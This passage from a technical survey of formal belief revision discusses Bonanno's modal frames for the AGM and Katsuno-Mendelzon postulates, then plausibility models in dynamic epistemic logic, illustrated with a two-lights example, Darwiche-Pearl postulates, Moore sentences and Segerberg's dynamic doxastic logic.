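Bonanno's two models of the lights differ only in f. Each has four states, s1 to s4, which correspond to the worlds w1 to w4. At every state the agent considers only s2 (both on) and s3 (both off) possible. The actual state is s1, where only A's light is on, so the agent's belief that the lights match is false.

| | Photograph | Robot |
|---|---|---|
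| f(s2, [b]) | {s2} | {s2} |
| f(s3, [b]) | {s2} | {s4} |
| Outcome O([b]) | {s2} | {s2, s4} |
| b > a at s2 | true | true |
| b > a at s3 | true | false |

For the input b, the models differ only in f(s3, [b]). The agent believes "if B's light is on, so is A's" with the photograph but not with the robot, because in the robot model the conditional is false at s3.

The photograph model's value for f(s3, [b]) is strange as a judgement of similarity. State s4 differs from s3 in one light and s2 differs from s3 in two, yet s2 counts as closest. The value makes sense only if "closest" reflects what the agent would conclude. The agent is sure that the lights match, so it would conclude from B's light being on that both are on. In Lindström's terms, the conditional in the photograph model is epistemic and the one in the robot model is ontic.

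Bonanno does not build this distinction into the semantics, but suggests using the indicative ("if φ is the case") when the agent has not ruled φ out and the subjunctive ("if φ were the case") when it has. This suggestion does not distinguish the two models, since the agent has not ruled out b in either.

### Frame correspondence

Modal logicians often match a principle with a property of frames. For example, "whatever the agent believes is true" holds in every model on a frame exactly when the frame's belief relation is reflexive. Bonanno does the same for postulates about belief change. A postulate is valid on a frame if it holds at every state of every model on that frame. It corresponds to a property if it is valid on exactly the frames that have the property.

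(K∗4), which requires an agent who does not disbelieve the input to keep all its old beliefs, corresponds to the following property:

If ℬ(s) and E overlap, then f(s′, E) ⊆ ℬ(s) ∩ E for every s′ in ℬ(s).

Believed states where the input holds therefore take priority over states that the agent has ruled out. Bonanno compares this with Stalnaker's principle for indicative conditionals. When speakers evaluate such a conditional at a world in the context set, the closest world where the antecedent is true should also be in the context set, if possible.

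To prove the correspondence, suppose first that a frame has the property, and take any model on it and any state s. If the agent does not disbelieve φ, then φ is true somewhere in ℬ(s), so the property applies to [φ]. Let ψ be an initial belief, which is therefore true throughout ℬ(s). For every s′ in ℬ(s), the set f(s′, [φ]) lies inside ℬ(s), so ψ is true throughout that set too. By the central rule, ψ is in K ∘ φ, so (K∗4) holds.

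Now suppose a frame lacks the property. Then for some state s there is an event E that overlaps ℬ(s), and a state s′ in ℬ(s) such that f(s′, E) is not contained in ℬ(s) ∩ E. Since f(s′, E) is contained in E, it must include a state outside ℬ(s). We can choose any valuation, so let the atom p be true exactly in E and the atom q exactly in ℬ(s). At s, the agent believes q and does not believe ¬p. But q is false somewhere in f(s′, E), so q is not in K ∘ p, and (K∗4) fails.

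The robot model is an instance of the second half, where E is [b], s′ is s3, and f(s3, [b]) contains s4, which the agent had ruled out. The atom p means that B's light is on. Since q is true exactly in s2 and s3, it means that the lights match. The agent loses the belief that they match.

The proof requires that we can choose the valuation freely. If every atom had the same truth value in s4 as in s2, the same sentences would be true in both states, and the agent would keep all its beliefs even on the robot's frame. A single model can therefore satisfy (K∗4) because of its valuation rather than its frame.

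### Properties for the AGM postulates

The remaining correspondences for revision are in Bonanno (2025), *A modal logic translation of the AGM axioms for belief revision*. The paper drops the three conditions on f to show what each contributes. The table restates the properties in terms of outcomes. Each property must hold for every state s and all non-empty events E and F, with E ∩ F also non-empty in the last two rows.

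| Postulate | Property of frames |
|---|---|
| (K∗1) Closure | none needed |
| (K∗2) Success | O(E) ⊆ E |
| (K∗3) Inclusion | ℬ(s) ∩ E ⊆ O(E) |
| (K∗4) Vacuity | if ℬ(s) ∩ E is not empty, then O(E) ⊆ ℬ(s) ∩ E |
| (K∗5) Consistency | O(E) is not empty |
| (K∗6) Extensionality | none needed |
| (K∗7) Superexpansion | O(E) ∩ F ⊆ O(E ∩ F) |
| (K∗8) Subexpansion | if O(E) ∩ F is not empty, then O(E ∩ F) ⊆ O(E) ∩ F |

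The original three conditions on f guarantee the properties for (K∗2), (K∗3) and (K∗5). For example, weak centering guarantees the property for (K∗3), because a believed state in E is among the closest E-states to itself. Only (K∗4), (K∗7) and (K∗8) require further conditions.

These properties constrain the outcome as a whole, rather than what f selects from each state. Bonanno shows that requiring f(s′, E) ∩ F ⊆ f(s′, E ∩ F) for each believed state s′ is sufficient for (K∗7) but not necessary. When the input narrows from E to E ∩ F, f may stop selecting a state in F from one believed state, provided that it still selects it from another. This is because the agent's new beliefs depend only on the union of the states that f selects from all the believed states.

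The July 2024 draft of Bonanno's original paper defines a revision frame by the properties for (K∗4) and (K∗8) alone, which do not guarantee (K∗7). Suppose an agent believes that both lights are on, so that ℬ(s) = {s2} at every state. If it learns that the lights differ, it concludes that only A's is on. If it learns anything else that contradicts its beliefs, it keeps every state where the input is true. The properties for (K∗4) and (K∗8) both hold. But if the agent learns that the lights are not both on, and then simply adds that they differ, it has no view about which one is on. If it instead revises by the conjunction, it believes that A's is on, so (K∗7) fails.

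The draft's theorem that revision frames always produce AGM revision is therefore false as stated. Its proof relies on the table's property for (K∗7), which the draft's definition omits. The 2025 paper adds this property and restates the theorem for frames that satisfy every property in the table. From here on, "revision frame" means a frame that satisfies all of them.

### Properties for the KM postulates

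Update shares several properties with revision. *The logic of KM belief update...* (Bonanno 2026) lists them in a similar table. The table here follows it, but still restricts (U7) and (U9) to complete beliefs, as the 2024 draft does.

| Postulate | Property of frames |
|---|---|
| (U1) | as for (K∗2) |
| (U2) | if ℬ(s) ⊆ E, then O(E) = ℬ(s) |
| (U3) | as for (K∗5) |
| (U4) | none needed |
| (U5) | as for (K∗7) |
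| (U6) | if O(E) ⊆ F and O(F) ⊆ E, then O(E) = O(F) |
| (U7), Bonanno's version | if ℬ(s) has one member, then O(E ∪ F) ⊆ O(E) ∪ O(F) |
| (U8) | none stated |
| (U9) | if ℬ(s) has one member, as for (K∗8) |

The robot model has the property for (U2) but not the one for (K∗4), because b is true in only one of the two believed states.

(U7) and (U9) are restricted to complete beliefs, which complicates the correspondence because whether an agent's beliefs are complete depends on the valuation as well as the frame. An agent can consider two states possible and still have complete beliefs if the states agree on every sentence. Bonanno solves this by proving that the two postulates hold at "focused" states, where ℬ(s) has a single member.

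A more serious problem is that the entry for (U7) is not Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulate. Their postulate joins two updated sentences with "and", which leaves the worlds that are outcomes of both updates. Bonanno instead takes the beliefs that the two updated belief sets have in common, which describe the worlds that are outcomes of either update. The resulting postulate already follows from (U1), (U4) and (U5).

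The two versions disagree about the following agent, which starts with only w2 (both on) open:

- Told that B's light is off, it leaves w1 and w3 open.
- Told that A's light is off, it leaves w3 and w4 open.
- Told that at least one of them is off, it leaves only w1 and w4 open.

Katsuno and Mendelzon's (U7) forbids this. World w3, where both lights are off, is a possible outcome of each of the first two inputs, so (U7) requires it to be a possible outcome of their disjunction. No preorder around w2 produces these responses, because neither w1 nor w4 is ranked strictly ahead of w3. Bonanno's version allows them, so it admits some operators that Katsuno and Mendelzon's rankings exclude.

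The 2026 paper also removes the restriction from both postulates, on the grounds that (U8) makes it unnecessary. This is correct for Bonanno's version of (U7) but not for (U9), since the earlier example of the robot's visit is a counterexample to the unrestricted postulate. The proof applies (U9) to the open worlds one by one, but (U9) places no constraint on a world whose update by φ rules out ψ, such as w3 in the robot example.

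### The characterization theorems

Because f applies only to non-empty events, the central rule gives a partial function, which covers only inputs that are true in at least one state. No state satisfies a contradiction, and a small model may also lack states for some consistent sentences. For example, if we delete s1 and s4 from the two-lights models, "the lights differ" is true in no state. Giordano and colleagues excluded such small models with their covering condition. Bonanno keeps them and asks whether the partial function extends to a full one.

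For revision, the theorem has two parts:

1. For every model on a revision frame and every state in it, the partial function extends to a function on all sentences that satisfies (K∗1) to (K∗8).
2. For every consistent belief set K and every AGM revision function ∗ for K, some model on a revision frame has a state where the agent's belief set is K and K ∘ φ = K ∗ φ for every consistent φ.

For the first part, Bonanno extends the function in the simplest way. If φ is true in no state, the agent gives up all its old beliefs and believes only φ and its consequences. The agent initially believed ¬φ in that case, so (K∗3) and (K∗4) hold trivially. The only delicate case is when φ is true in some state but φ ∧ ψ is true in none. Then K ∗ φ contains ¬ψ, so (K∗8) does not apply. Adding ψ to K ∗ φ gives the inconsistent belief set, which contains every formula, so (K∗7) holds too. The theorem needs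 only that some extension exists, so Bonanno does not defend this one as natural.

For the second part, Bonanno takes all possible worlds as states and sets ℬ(s) = [K] at every state. For each s in [K], f(s, [φ]) is [K ∗ φ]. The outcome is then [K ∗ φ], as the theorem requires, and the conditions on f follow from the postulates. For example, weak centering follows from (K∗3), which implies that every world in [K] where φ is true is also in [K ∗ φ]. Centering would fail whenever several worlds in [K] satisfy φ, so Bonanno assumes only weak centering.

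A parallel theorem holds for update frames, which satisfy the properties for (U1) to (U7). Another holds for the strong version of update, in which (U9) replaces (U6) and (U7). Because of the difference over (U7), the first theorem describes a somewhat wider class of operators than Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem.

The proof for update uses the same construction, with f(s, [φ]) = [K ⋄ φ] for every believed world s. In the robot example, this gives f(s2, [b]) = f(s3, [b]) = {s2, s4}. The agent ends up with the right beliefs, but the model no longer represents the robot as leaving s2 unchanged and turning s3 into s4. If we read f(s2, [b]) as the update of s2 alone, it violates (U2), because b is already true at s2. The property for (U2) does not prevent this, because the agent never considers s2 the only possible world.

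This also bears on (U8), which requires the update of K to combine the updates of the individual worlds in [K]. Bonanno regards the postulate as superfluous because the central rule already takes a union over the believed states. But for a single K, any outcome can be written as such a union by having f select the whole outcome at every believed state. The theorem therefore shows that f can reproduce any single agent's updates, but it does not show that f describes how each world would change. In the hand-built robot model, f does describe how each world would change, but only because Bonanno chose f with the robot in mind.

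### Belief, conditionals and necessity in one language

The central rule refers to a conditional that the agent believes, but so far the language contains only Boolean sentences, which are built from atoms with connectives such as "not" and "or". The two later papers add three operators, with these truth conditions:

- Bα ("the agent believes α") is true at s if α is true throughout ℬ(s).
- α > β is true at s if f(s, [α]) ⊆ [β], or if α is true in no state.
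- □α ("α is necessary") is true at s if α is true in every state.

The statement that ψ is in K ∗ φ then becomes the formula B(φ > ψ), and each postulate becomes an axiom or a rule of inference. In the table, ◇φ abbreviates ¬□¬φ, which means that φ is true in at least one state. The letters φ, ψ and χ stand for Boolean sentences.

| Postulate | Modal axiom or rule |
|---|---|
| (K∗1) | (B(φ > ψ) ∧ B(φ > (ψ → χ))) → B(φ > χ) |
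| (K∗2), (U1) | B(φ > φ) |
| (K∗3) | (◇φ ∧ B(φ > ψ)) → B(φ → ψ) |
| (K∗4) | (¬B¬φ ∧ B(φ → ψ)) → B(φ > ψ) |
| (K∗5), (U3) | from ¬φ, infer B(φ > ψ); and (◇φ ∧ B(φ > ψ)) → ¬B(φ > ¬ψ) |
| (K∗6), (U4) | from φ ↔ ψ, infer B(φ > χ) ↔ B(ψ > χ) |
| (K∗7), (U5) | (◇(φ ∧ ψ) ∧ B((φ ∧ ψ) > χ)) → B(φ > (ψ → χ)) |
| (K∗8) | (¬B(φ > ¬ψ) ∧ B(φ > (ψ → χ))) → B((φ ∧ ψ) > (ψ ∧ χ)) |
| (U2) | Bφ → (Bψ ↔ B(φ > ψ)) |
| (U6) | (◇(φ ∧ ψ) ∧ B(φ > ψ) ∧ B(ψ > φ)) → (B(φ > χ) ↔ B(ψ > χ)) |
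| (U7), Bonanno's version | (◇φ ∧ ◇ψ ∧ B(φ > χ) ∧ B(ψ > χ)) → B((φ ∨ ψ) > χ) |

The modal axioms correspond to the same frame properties as the postulates, so the translation is exact. The logic includes a necessity operator because a conditional whose antecedent is true nowhere is automatically true. Without ◇φ in the axiom for (K∗5), such a φ would be a counterexample, since the agent would believe both φ > ψ and φ > ¬ψ.

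Critics object that (K∗2) makes agents believe whatever they hear, but here it becomes the uncontroversial B(φ > φ), which means that the agent believes that if φ is the case, then φ is the case.

Under the axiom for (K∗4), an agent that has not ruled out φ and believes the material conditional φ → ψ must also believe the conditional φ > ψ. The axiom fails in the robot model, where the agent believes b → a but not b > a. The axiom for (K∗3) gives the converse.

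(K∗8) concerns a hypothesis that becomes more specific. Suppose an agent believes that both lights are on, and that if they are not both on, exactly one is. Let φ be "the lights are not both on" and ψ be "B's light is off". The agent does not believe that if φ, then B's light is on, but it does believe that if φ, then A's light is on if B's is off. By the axiom, it must believe that if φ and ψ, then B's light is off and A's is on. Since φ ∧ ψ is equivalent to ψ, the agent believes that if B's light is off, A's is on.

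The same operators can also express expansion and contraction, as Bonanno had found in *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023). If the agent does not disbelieve φ, ψ belongs to the expansion K + φ exactly when the agent believes φ → ψ. When the agent contracts by φ, it keeps ψ exactly when Bψ ∧ B(¬φ > ψ) is true, so it keeps the beliefs it would also hold on the hypothesis that φ is false.

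Bonanno states the axioms for revision and update in the same language, so they can be compared by ordinary proof. He shows that every axiom for update is a theorem of the logic for revision.

### How the frames avoid Gärdenfors's theorem

The central rule is a version of the Ramsey test. Bonanno argues that Gärdenfors's theorem, on which the Ramsey test conflicts with the AGM postulates, does not apply here because the belief sets contain only Boolean sentences. As on Levi's view, the inclusion of one belief set in another then implies nothing about conditionals.

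This explains why the proof fails, but the agents in these models still believe conditionals, even if K does not contain them. The three agents from the proof are therefore worth checking. One believes only that A's light is on, another only that B's is, and the third that both are. All three then learn that the lights are not both on.

Suppose that the first agent considers s1 and s2 possible, and the second considers s2 and s4 possible. Let E be the event that the lights are not both on. The property for (K∗4) requires f(s2, E) to contain only s1 for the first agent and only s4 for the second. Since f(s2, E) cannot be empty, no revision frame includes both agents. The same argument shows that whenever ℬ(x) and ℬ(y) overlap in a revision frame, one must contain the other.

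The agents can still appear in one model if we add a state t that agrees with s2 on both lights. The first agent then considers s1 and s2 possible, and the second considers s4 and t possible. Among the states where the lights are not both on, s1 is closest to s2 and s4 is closest to t. "If the lights are not both on, A's is on" is therefore true at s2 and false at t, although the two states agree on every Boolean sentence.

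Whether the third agent considers only s2 possible or only t, it does not believe all the conditionals of both other agents. Lindström reached the same conclusion by letting the meaning of a conditional depend on the speaker's beliefs. Bonanno's frames build this dependence into the states, so a state has to represent more than an assignment of truth values.

### Nested formulas

The axioms in the table apply only to Boolean φ, ψ and χ, but the language also allows nested operators. Bonanno suggests investigating several such formulas. One is B(φ > ψ) → BB(φ > ψ), which means that an agent who believes a conditional also believes that it believes the conditional. Another is B(Bφ > Bψ), which means that the agent believes that if it believed φ, it would believe ψ.

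The second formula is close to an alternative reading of revision that Bonanno attributes to Leitgeb, on which ψ is in K ∗ φ when the agent would believe ψ if it believed φ. The two-lights models show how much this differs from believing φ > ψ. At every state, the agent considers it possible that the state is s3, where B's light is off, so it never believes b. B(b > ¬Bb) is therefore true in both models: the agent believes that if B's light is on, the agent does not believe that the light is on. This belief is reasonable for an agent standing outside the rooms.

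But if K ∗ b could contain sentences about beliefs, it would contain "B's light is on and I do not believe that it is", which nobody who had just seen the photograph should believe. The restriction to Boolean sentences hides this difference between supposing something and learning it, which is relevant to Bonanno's proposal to read AGM as a theory of supposition.

Bonanno also hopes that formulas such as B(φ > (ψ > χ)) might help characterize repeated revision, but the photograph model suggests a difficulty. Suppose that B's light is on, which leads to s2, and then that A's light is off. The agent initially considered s3 possible, and A's light is off there, so the property for (K∗4) requires f(s2, [¬a]) to be {s3}. The agent therefore believes that if B's light is on, then if A's is off, B's is off too, so the first hypothesis is lost when the second is added.

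The AGM postulates permit this result for two successive revisions, but they also permit an agent who has seen the photograph and then hears that A's light is off to conclude that the lights do not match. The frame excludes this because f still gives priority to the states the agent initially considered possible. A nested conditional could represent a second revision only if the closest states changed when the agent's beliefs did.

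## Plausibility models in dynamic epistemic logic

A second revision goes wrong in Bonanno's frames because the closest states stay the same when the agent's beliefs change. Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) avoids this by representing an informative event, such as an announcement, as an operation that turns one Kripke model into another. Its models can include several agents, with beliefs about the facts and about their own and each other's beliefs.

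The early systems dealt badly with announcements that contradicted an agent's beliefs, because they removed every state where the announcement was false. Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, illustrate the problem with an agent who wrongly believes ¬p and considers only one state possible. Announcing p removes that state, so the agent considers no state possible and therefore believes every sentence.

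To recover from a surprise, the agent needs other states to fall back on, and a ranking like Grove's provides them. Board (2004), van Benthem's *Dynamic logic for belief revision* (2007), and Baltag and Smets's *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (2008) develop models that combine such a ranking with the methods of DEL.

### Belief and conditional belief

A plausibility model has a set of states, a valuation and, for each agent, a preorder on the states, where s ≤ t means that the agent considers s at least as plausible as t. The preorder relates two states, in one direction or both, exactly when the agent cannot tell them apart for certain. This divides the states into groups, with a total ranking inside each. Every non-empty set of states in a group must have at least one most plausible member.

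What an agent believes at a state s depends only on the group that contains s:

- The agent knows φ, written Kφ, if φ is true throughout the group.
- It believes φ, written Bφ, if φ is true in the most plausible states of the group.
- It believes ψ conditional on φ, written B(ψ | φ), if ψ is true in the most plausible φ-states of the group.

Beliefs can be false because s need not be among the most plausible states, but whatever the agent knows is true because s always belongs to its own group. The agent has the same beliefs at every state in a group, so it always knows what it believes. Van Benthem's version relaxes this by letting the ranking vary from state to state.

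The agent in the earlier example believes that both lights are on. From most to least plausible, it ranks the states s2 (both lights on), s1 (only A's on), s4 (only B's on) and s3 (both off). Conditional on B's light being off, the agent believes that A's is on, because s1 is more plausible than s3. Conditional on A's light being off, it believes that B's is on, because s4 is more plausible than s3.

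Let K ∗ φ be the set of factual sentences ψ for which B(ψ | φ) is true. For factual inputs, this operation satisfies every AGM postulate except (K∗5). The axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conditional Doxastic Logic* include direct counterparts of three postulates:

- (K∗2): B(φ | φ).
- (K∗7): B(χ | φ ∧ ψ) → B(ψ → χ | φ).
- (K∗8): ¬B(¬ψ | φ) → (B(χ | φ) → B(χ | φ ∧ ψ)).

(K∗3) and (K∗4) follow by taking φ to be a tautology in the last two. (K∗5) fails if φ is consistent but the agent knows φ is false. The group then contains no φ-states, so the agent believes everything conditional on φ. In *DDL as an "Internalization" of Dynamic Belief Revision*, Baltag, Fiutek and Smets (2014) replace the postulate with a weaker one, on which K ∗ φ is inconsistent exactly when the agent knows ¬φ. They consider this unavoidable in any logic with beliefs that nothing can overturn.

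### Announcements and upgrades

Conditional belief describes how an agent is disposed to respond to φ, but it leaves the model unchanged. Three operations do change it:

- A public announcement, !φ, removes every state where φ is false. It can happen only if φ is true.
- A radical upgrade, ⇑φ, puts every φ-state ahead of every ¬φ-state and keeps the old order within each of the two sets.
- A conservative upgrade, ↑φ, puts the most plausible φ-states first and keeps the old order among all the others.

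Van Benthem describes announcements as hard information and upgrades as soft information. A card player who sees the ace of spades on the table knows that nobody holds it. An opponent's smile makes it more plausible that they have a trump, but they may still have none.

Suppose our agent learns that B's light is off. The last column of the table gives what the agent will believe if it then learns that A's light is off too.

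| Operation | New ranking | New belief | Belief after also learning ¬a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of ¬b | s1, s3 | only A's is on | both are off |
| Radical upgrade by ¬b | s1, s3, s2, s4 | only A's is on | both are off |
| Conservative upgrade by ¬b | s1, s2, s4, s3 | only A's is on | only B's is on |

All three operations lead to the same belief at first, because each puts the old ranking's best ¬b-state on top. They differ in what comes below it. After the conservative upgrade, the agent stops believing the first report when it hears the second, although the two are compatible. The announcement and the radical upgrade would differ if a third report said that B's light was on, because the radical upgrade keeps the states where it is on and the announcement removes them.

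A true announcement can also give the agent a new false belief. Suppose only B's light is on, so the actual state is s4. The agent believes both lights are on, so it is wrong about A but right about B. If it hears the true announcement that the lights are not both on, it removes s2 and concludes that only A's is on, which makes it wrong about B as well.

Van Benthem and Smets call a belief safe if it is true in every state at least as plausible as the actual one. No true announcement of a fact can overturn a safe belief, because the actual state remains after the announcement, so the most plausible remaining states are at least as plausible as the actual one. In s4, the agent safely believes that at least one light is on, since that is true in s2, s1 and s4. Its belief about B is not safe, because B's light is off in s1.

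### Reduction axioms

Let [⇑φ]ψ mean that ψ is true after a radical upgrade by φ. A reduction axiom translates such a sentence into one about the model before the upgrade. The translation is easy for atoms, because an upgrade does not change the facts. Negation and conjunction are also straightforward: for example, [⇑φ]¬ψ is equivalent to ¬[⇑φ]ψ. For belief, van Benthem's axiom is:

[⇑φ]Bψ ↔ (◇φ ∧ B([⇑φ]ψ | φ)) ∨ (¬◇φ ∧ B[⇑φ]ψ)

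Here ◇φ means that φ is true in at least one state in the agent's group. If it is, the most plausible states after the upgrade are those that were the most plausible φ-states before it. The agent will therefore believe ψ if ψ will be true in each of them after the upgrade. If φ is true nowhere in the group, the upgrade does not change the ranking there, and ordinary belief replaces conditional belief.

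For a factual ψ, [⇑φ]ψ is equivalent to ψ. If the agent has not ruled out φ, the axiom then reduces to a form of the Ramsey test restricted to facts, in which the agent will believe ψ after the upgrade exactly when it already believes ψ conditional on φ.

Repeated revision requires an axiom for conditional beliefs too, because they determine how the agent will respond to the next input. For factual sentences, it is:

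[⇑φ]B(ψ | χ) ↔ (◇(φ ∧ χ) ∧ B(ψ | φ ∧ χ)) ∨ (¬◇(φ ∧ χ) ∧ B(ψ | χ))

After the upgrade, the best χ-states are the best (φ ∧ χ)-states in the old ranking. If there are none, the best χ-states are the same as before. In the example, φ is ¬b and χ is ¬a. Both formulas are true in s3, so the agent will believe, conditional on A's light being off, that both lights are off.

For a conservative upgrade, the test is instead whether χ is true in at least one of the most plausible φ-states. Here the single most plausible φ-state is s1, where A's light is on, so the agent keeps its old conditional belief that if A's light is off, B's is on.

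We can eliminate every upgrade operator from a sentence by applying these axioms repeatedly, starting with the innermost operator. Adding the reduction axioms to a complete set of axioms for conditional belief therefore gives a complete logic of upgrades. We could not do this with ordinary belief alone, because two agents with the same beliefs can respond differently to the same upgrade.

Van Benthem also proves a converse, that radical upgrade is the only operation on rankings that satisfies the axiom for conditional belief. If χ is true in exactly two states, the agent's beliefs conditional on χ show which of the two is more plausible, as in Katsuno and Mendelzon's method of pairs. The axiom therefore determines the new order of any two states. A postulate about unconditional beliefs determines only which states are most plausible, so the AGM postulates cannot distinguish the three operations.

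### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates from 1997 restrict how an agent may respond to ψ after it has already revised by φ:

- (DP1) If ψ implies φ, revising by φ and then by ψ gives the same beliefs as revising by ψ alone.
- (DP2) If ψ implies ¬φ, revising by φ and then by ψ also gives the same beliefs as revising by ψ alone.
- (DP3) If the agent would believe φ after revising by ψ alone, it believes φ after revising by φ and then by ψ.
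- (DP4) If the agent would not believe ¬φ after revising by ψ alone, it does not believe ¬φ after revising by φ and then by ψ.

These postulates cannot hold for a revision operator that depends only on the agent's belief set. Suppose one agent believes only that the lights match, and another believes only that B's light is on. Both learn that both lights are on, which is compatible with what each believes, so they end up with the same belief set. Both then learn that A's light is off, which contradicts the first report. By (DP2), each must now believe what it would have believed without that first report. The first agent must believe that both lights are off, and the second that A's is off and B's is on. But an operator that depends only on the belief set must give both agents the same beliefs.

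Darwiche and Pearl therefore formulated their postulates for epistemic states, which include more than a belief set. Here, a plausibility ranking is enough to represent an epistemic state. After the first report, both agents rank s2 as most plausible, but one ranks s3 second and the other s4.

Each postulate corresponds to a condition on how revision by φ changes the ranking:

- (DP1) keeps the order among the φ-states.
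- (DP2) keeps the order among the ¬φ-states.
- (DP3) keeps a φ-state strictly ahead of a ¬φ-state if it was strictly ahead before.
- (DP4) keeps a φ-state at least as plausible as a ¬φ-state if it was so before.

Radical upgrade satisfies all four by definition. Conservative upgrade does too, because it moves to the top only φ-states that were already ahead of all other φ-states. Public announcement satisfies (DP1), (DP3) and (DP4) but violates (DP2), because it removes every ¬φ-state and so leaves no states for an agent who then revises by a sentence that implies ¬φ. True announcements of facts never contradict each other, so this matters only if a later report may be false or the earlier "announcement" was a mistake.

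The postulates do not determine what our agent should think about B's light when it learns that A's is off. A stronger requirement, that the agent should still believe φ after learning φ and then ψ if the two are compatible, would settle this. Radical upgrade satisfies the requirement, but conservative upgrade does not. However, radical upgrade lets one report outweigh any amount of earlier evidence, since it makes even the least plausible φ-state more plausible than every ¬φ-state. Which upgrade is better therefore depends on how much the agent trusts the report.

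Van Benthem overlooks the difference between radical and conservative upgrades at one point. According to the 2007 paper, when two factual inputs are compatible, conservatively upgrading by one and then the other leads to the same beliefs as a single conservative upgrade by their conjunction. In the lights example, however, upgrading by ¬b and then by ¬a leads to the belief that only B's light is on, while upgrading by ¬a ∧ ¬b leads to the belief that both are off. The principle holds for radical upgrades, and it holds for conservative ones if the second input is compatible with what the agent believes after the first.

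(DP2) is also open to question. Suppose an agent believes that both lights are off, and a witness then tells it that both are on. The agent then sees that A's light is off. By (DP2), it must again believe that both are off, as if the witness had never spoken, although the witness may have been wrong only about A. The result can change if the witness reports on the two lights separately. Let the agent rank s3 first, s1 and s4 equal second, and s2 last. After radical upgrades by a, then b, then ¬a, s4 is on top and the agent believes the report about B. Under (DP2), a conjunction is a single piece of information that the agent must keep or discard whole, but we don't usually discard everything a witness said because of one mistake.

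### Moore sentences

Suppose the agent thinks both lights are on, and someone reliable tells them, "B's light is off, and you do not believe it is." This has the form p ∧ ¬Bp ("p, and you do not believe p"). Logicians call this a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore.

Initially, the agent does not believe at any state that B's light is off. The Moore sentence is therefore true exactly where B's light is off, in s1 and s3, and all three operations have the same effect as for the simple input ¬b. They make s1 the most plausible state, so the agent believes at every state that B's light is off. The second half of the Moore sentence is now false everywhere, so the agent believes that the whole sentence is false.

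This violates (K∗2), the Success postulate, but the agent has made no mistake. The sentence was true when the agent heard it, and the agent drew the right conclusion about the light. To obey (K∗2), the agent would have to believe both that the light is off and that it does not believe this, which is impossible for an agent that knows its own beliefs.

Conditional belief still satisfies B(φ | φ), even when φ is a Moore sentence, because it evaluates φ in the unchanged model. Baltag and colleagues interpret B(ψ | φ) as what the agent would believe, after revising by φ, about whether ψ was true before the revision. Here the agent would believe that B's light was off and that it had not believed this. This also explains the odd result in Bonanno's frames, where the agent believes that if B's light is on, it does not believe the light is on. The conditional is about what the agent believes now,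 before it has seen the photograph.

For factual sentences, the distinction makes no difference, because revision does not change whether they are true. (K∗2) then follows from the reduction axiom whenever the agent has not ruled out the input. AGM needs its restriction to factual sentences, because (K∗2) is false without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls changes of belief static if they concern fixed truths, and dynamic if the situation the agent has beliefs about includes those beliefs. Sentences about beliefs can therefore change their truth value during a revision even if the world is static in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense.

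### Segerberg's dynamic doxastic logic

Krister Segerberg had already brought belief revision into the language of modal logic in the 1990s. In his dynamic doxastic logic (DDL), the sentence [∗φ]ψ means that ψ is true after the agent revises their beliefs by φ. Basic DDL allows only factual sentences as inputs, while full DDL also allows sentences about beliefs.

Segerberg proposed axioms for full DDL that include [∗φ]Bφ, which is (K∗2) for every sentence. Baltag and colleagues show that this axiom is false in some of Segerberg's own models. It fails, for example, when an agent that knows its own beliefs and has no opinion about p revises by p ∧ ¬Bp. The sentence is compatible with the agent's beliefs, so revision is expansion and leaves at least one state open. The agent now believes p, and so believes that it believes p. By the axiom, it must also believe that it does not believe p. No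 state satisfies both beliefs, so the agent cannot hold both while a state is open.

Lindström and Rabinowicz had noticed a similar paradox. Their first response was to give up a version of (K∗4), and their second was to interpret beliefs after a revision as being about how things were before it. Baltag and colleagues agree with the second idea but object that it changes the meaning of [∗φ]. They prefer to leave the operator as it is and give up the axiom.

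DDL also differs from DEL in where the change takes place. A DDL model contains many systems of spheres, which Segerberg calls onions, and a revision moves the agent from one onion to another within the same model, whereas a revision in DEL produces a new model. Baltag and colleagues show that this difference is not fundamental by defining the three operations as relations between onions.

For our agent, the onion consists of {s2}, {s1, s2}, {s1, s2, s4} and the set of all four states. Announcing ¬b keeps the part of each sphere where ¬b is true and discards any empty results, which leaves {s1} and {s1, s3}. A radical upgrade keeps these two spheres and adds s1 and s3 to each of the old ones. The new onion is {s1}, {s1, s3}, {s1, s2, s3} and the full set, which corresponds to the ranking s1, s3, s2, s4. A conservative upgrade starts with {s1} and adds s1 to each of the old spheres.

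DDL can leave the revision operation unspecified and constrain it with postulates, as AGM does, whereas DEL starts with a particular operation. Van Benthem's *Two Logical Faces of Belief Revision* (2012) uses frame correspondence to bring the two approaches into one setting. For example, the proof that only radical upgrade satisfies its reduction axiom starts with a postulate about an unspecified operation and ends with a definition of that operation.

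### Private events

An announcement or upgrade affects every agent in the same way, but people often learn things without others noticing. DEL represents such cases with event models. An event model contains possible events, each with a precondition that must be true for the event to happen. It also ranks the events by plausibility for each agent. The new states are the pairs (s, e) in which the precondition of event e is true at state s.

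Baltag and Smets rank state-event pairs by priority update, which orders them first by the plausibility of their events and uses the old ranking of states only to break ties. A radical upgrade by φ is the special case with two events, one with precondition φ and the other with precondition ¬φ, where the agent finds the first more plausible. Priority update can thus replace many revision policies, with each policy represented by a different event model.

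In an example from van Benthem and Smets, a coin lies on a table where neither Alice nor Bob can see its upper face, and both believe that it shows heads. Bob secretly looks and sees that it does. The event model has three events: Bob sees heads, Bob sees tails, and nothing happens. Alice considers it most plausible that nothing happens. The updated model has four states. In the actual state, Bob knows that the coin shows heads, and Alice believes that neither of them knows.

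Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale, in *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs* (2026), object that models of this kind cannot represent truly private updates. They argue that agents can work out each other's beliefs only if they all know the whole model, which would reveal the rankings and so leak private information. Their method uses an ordinary Kripke model without plausibility rankings. It divides the model into separate parts for the agents and, after an event, keeps only the states reachable from the actual one. So far, it covers only cases where agents gain beliefs.

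The objection has less force if the model is only the modeller's description, which the agents do not need to know. But plausibility models limit how private an event can be. The actual state always belongs to an agent's own group, so Alice can wrongly believe that Bob did not look, but she must still regard his look as possible, however implausible.

### Events that change the facts

The operations so far cannot represent the robot example because they do not change the facts at any state. DEL can also include events that change these facts, and van Benthem notes that DEL's methods then extend to update in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense.

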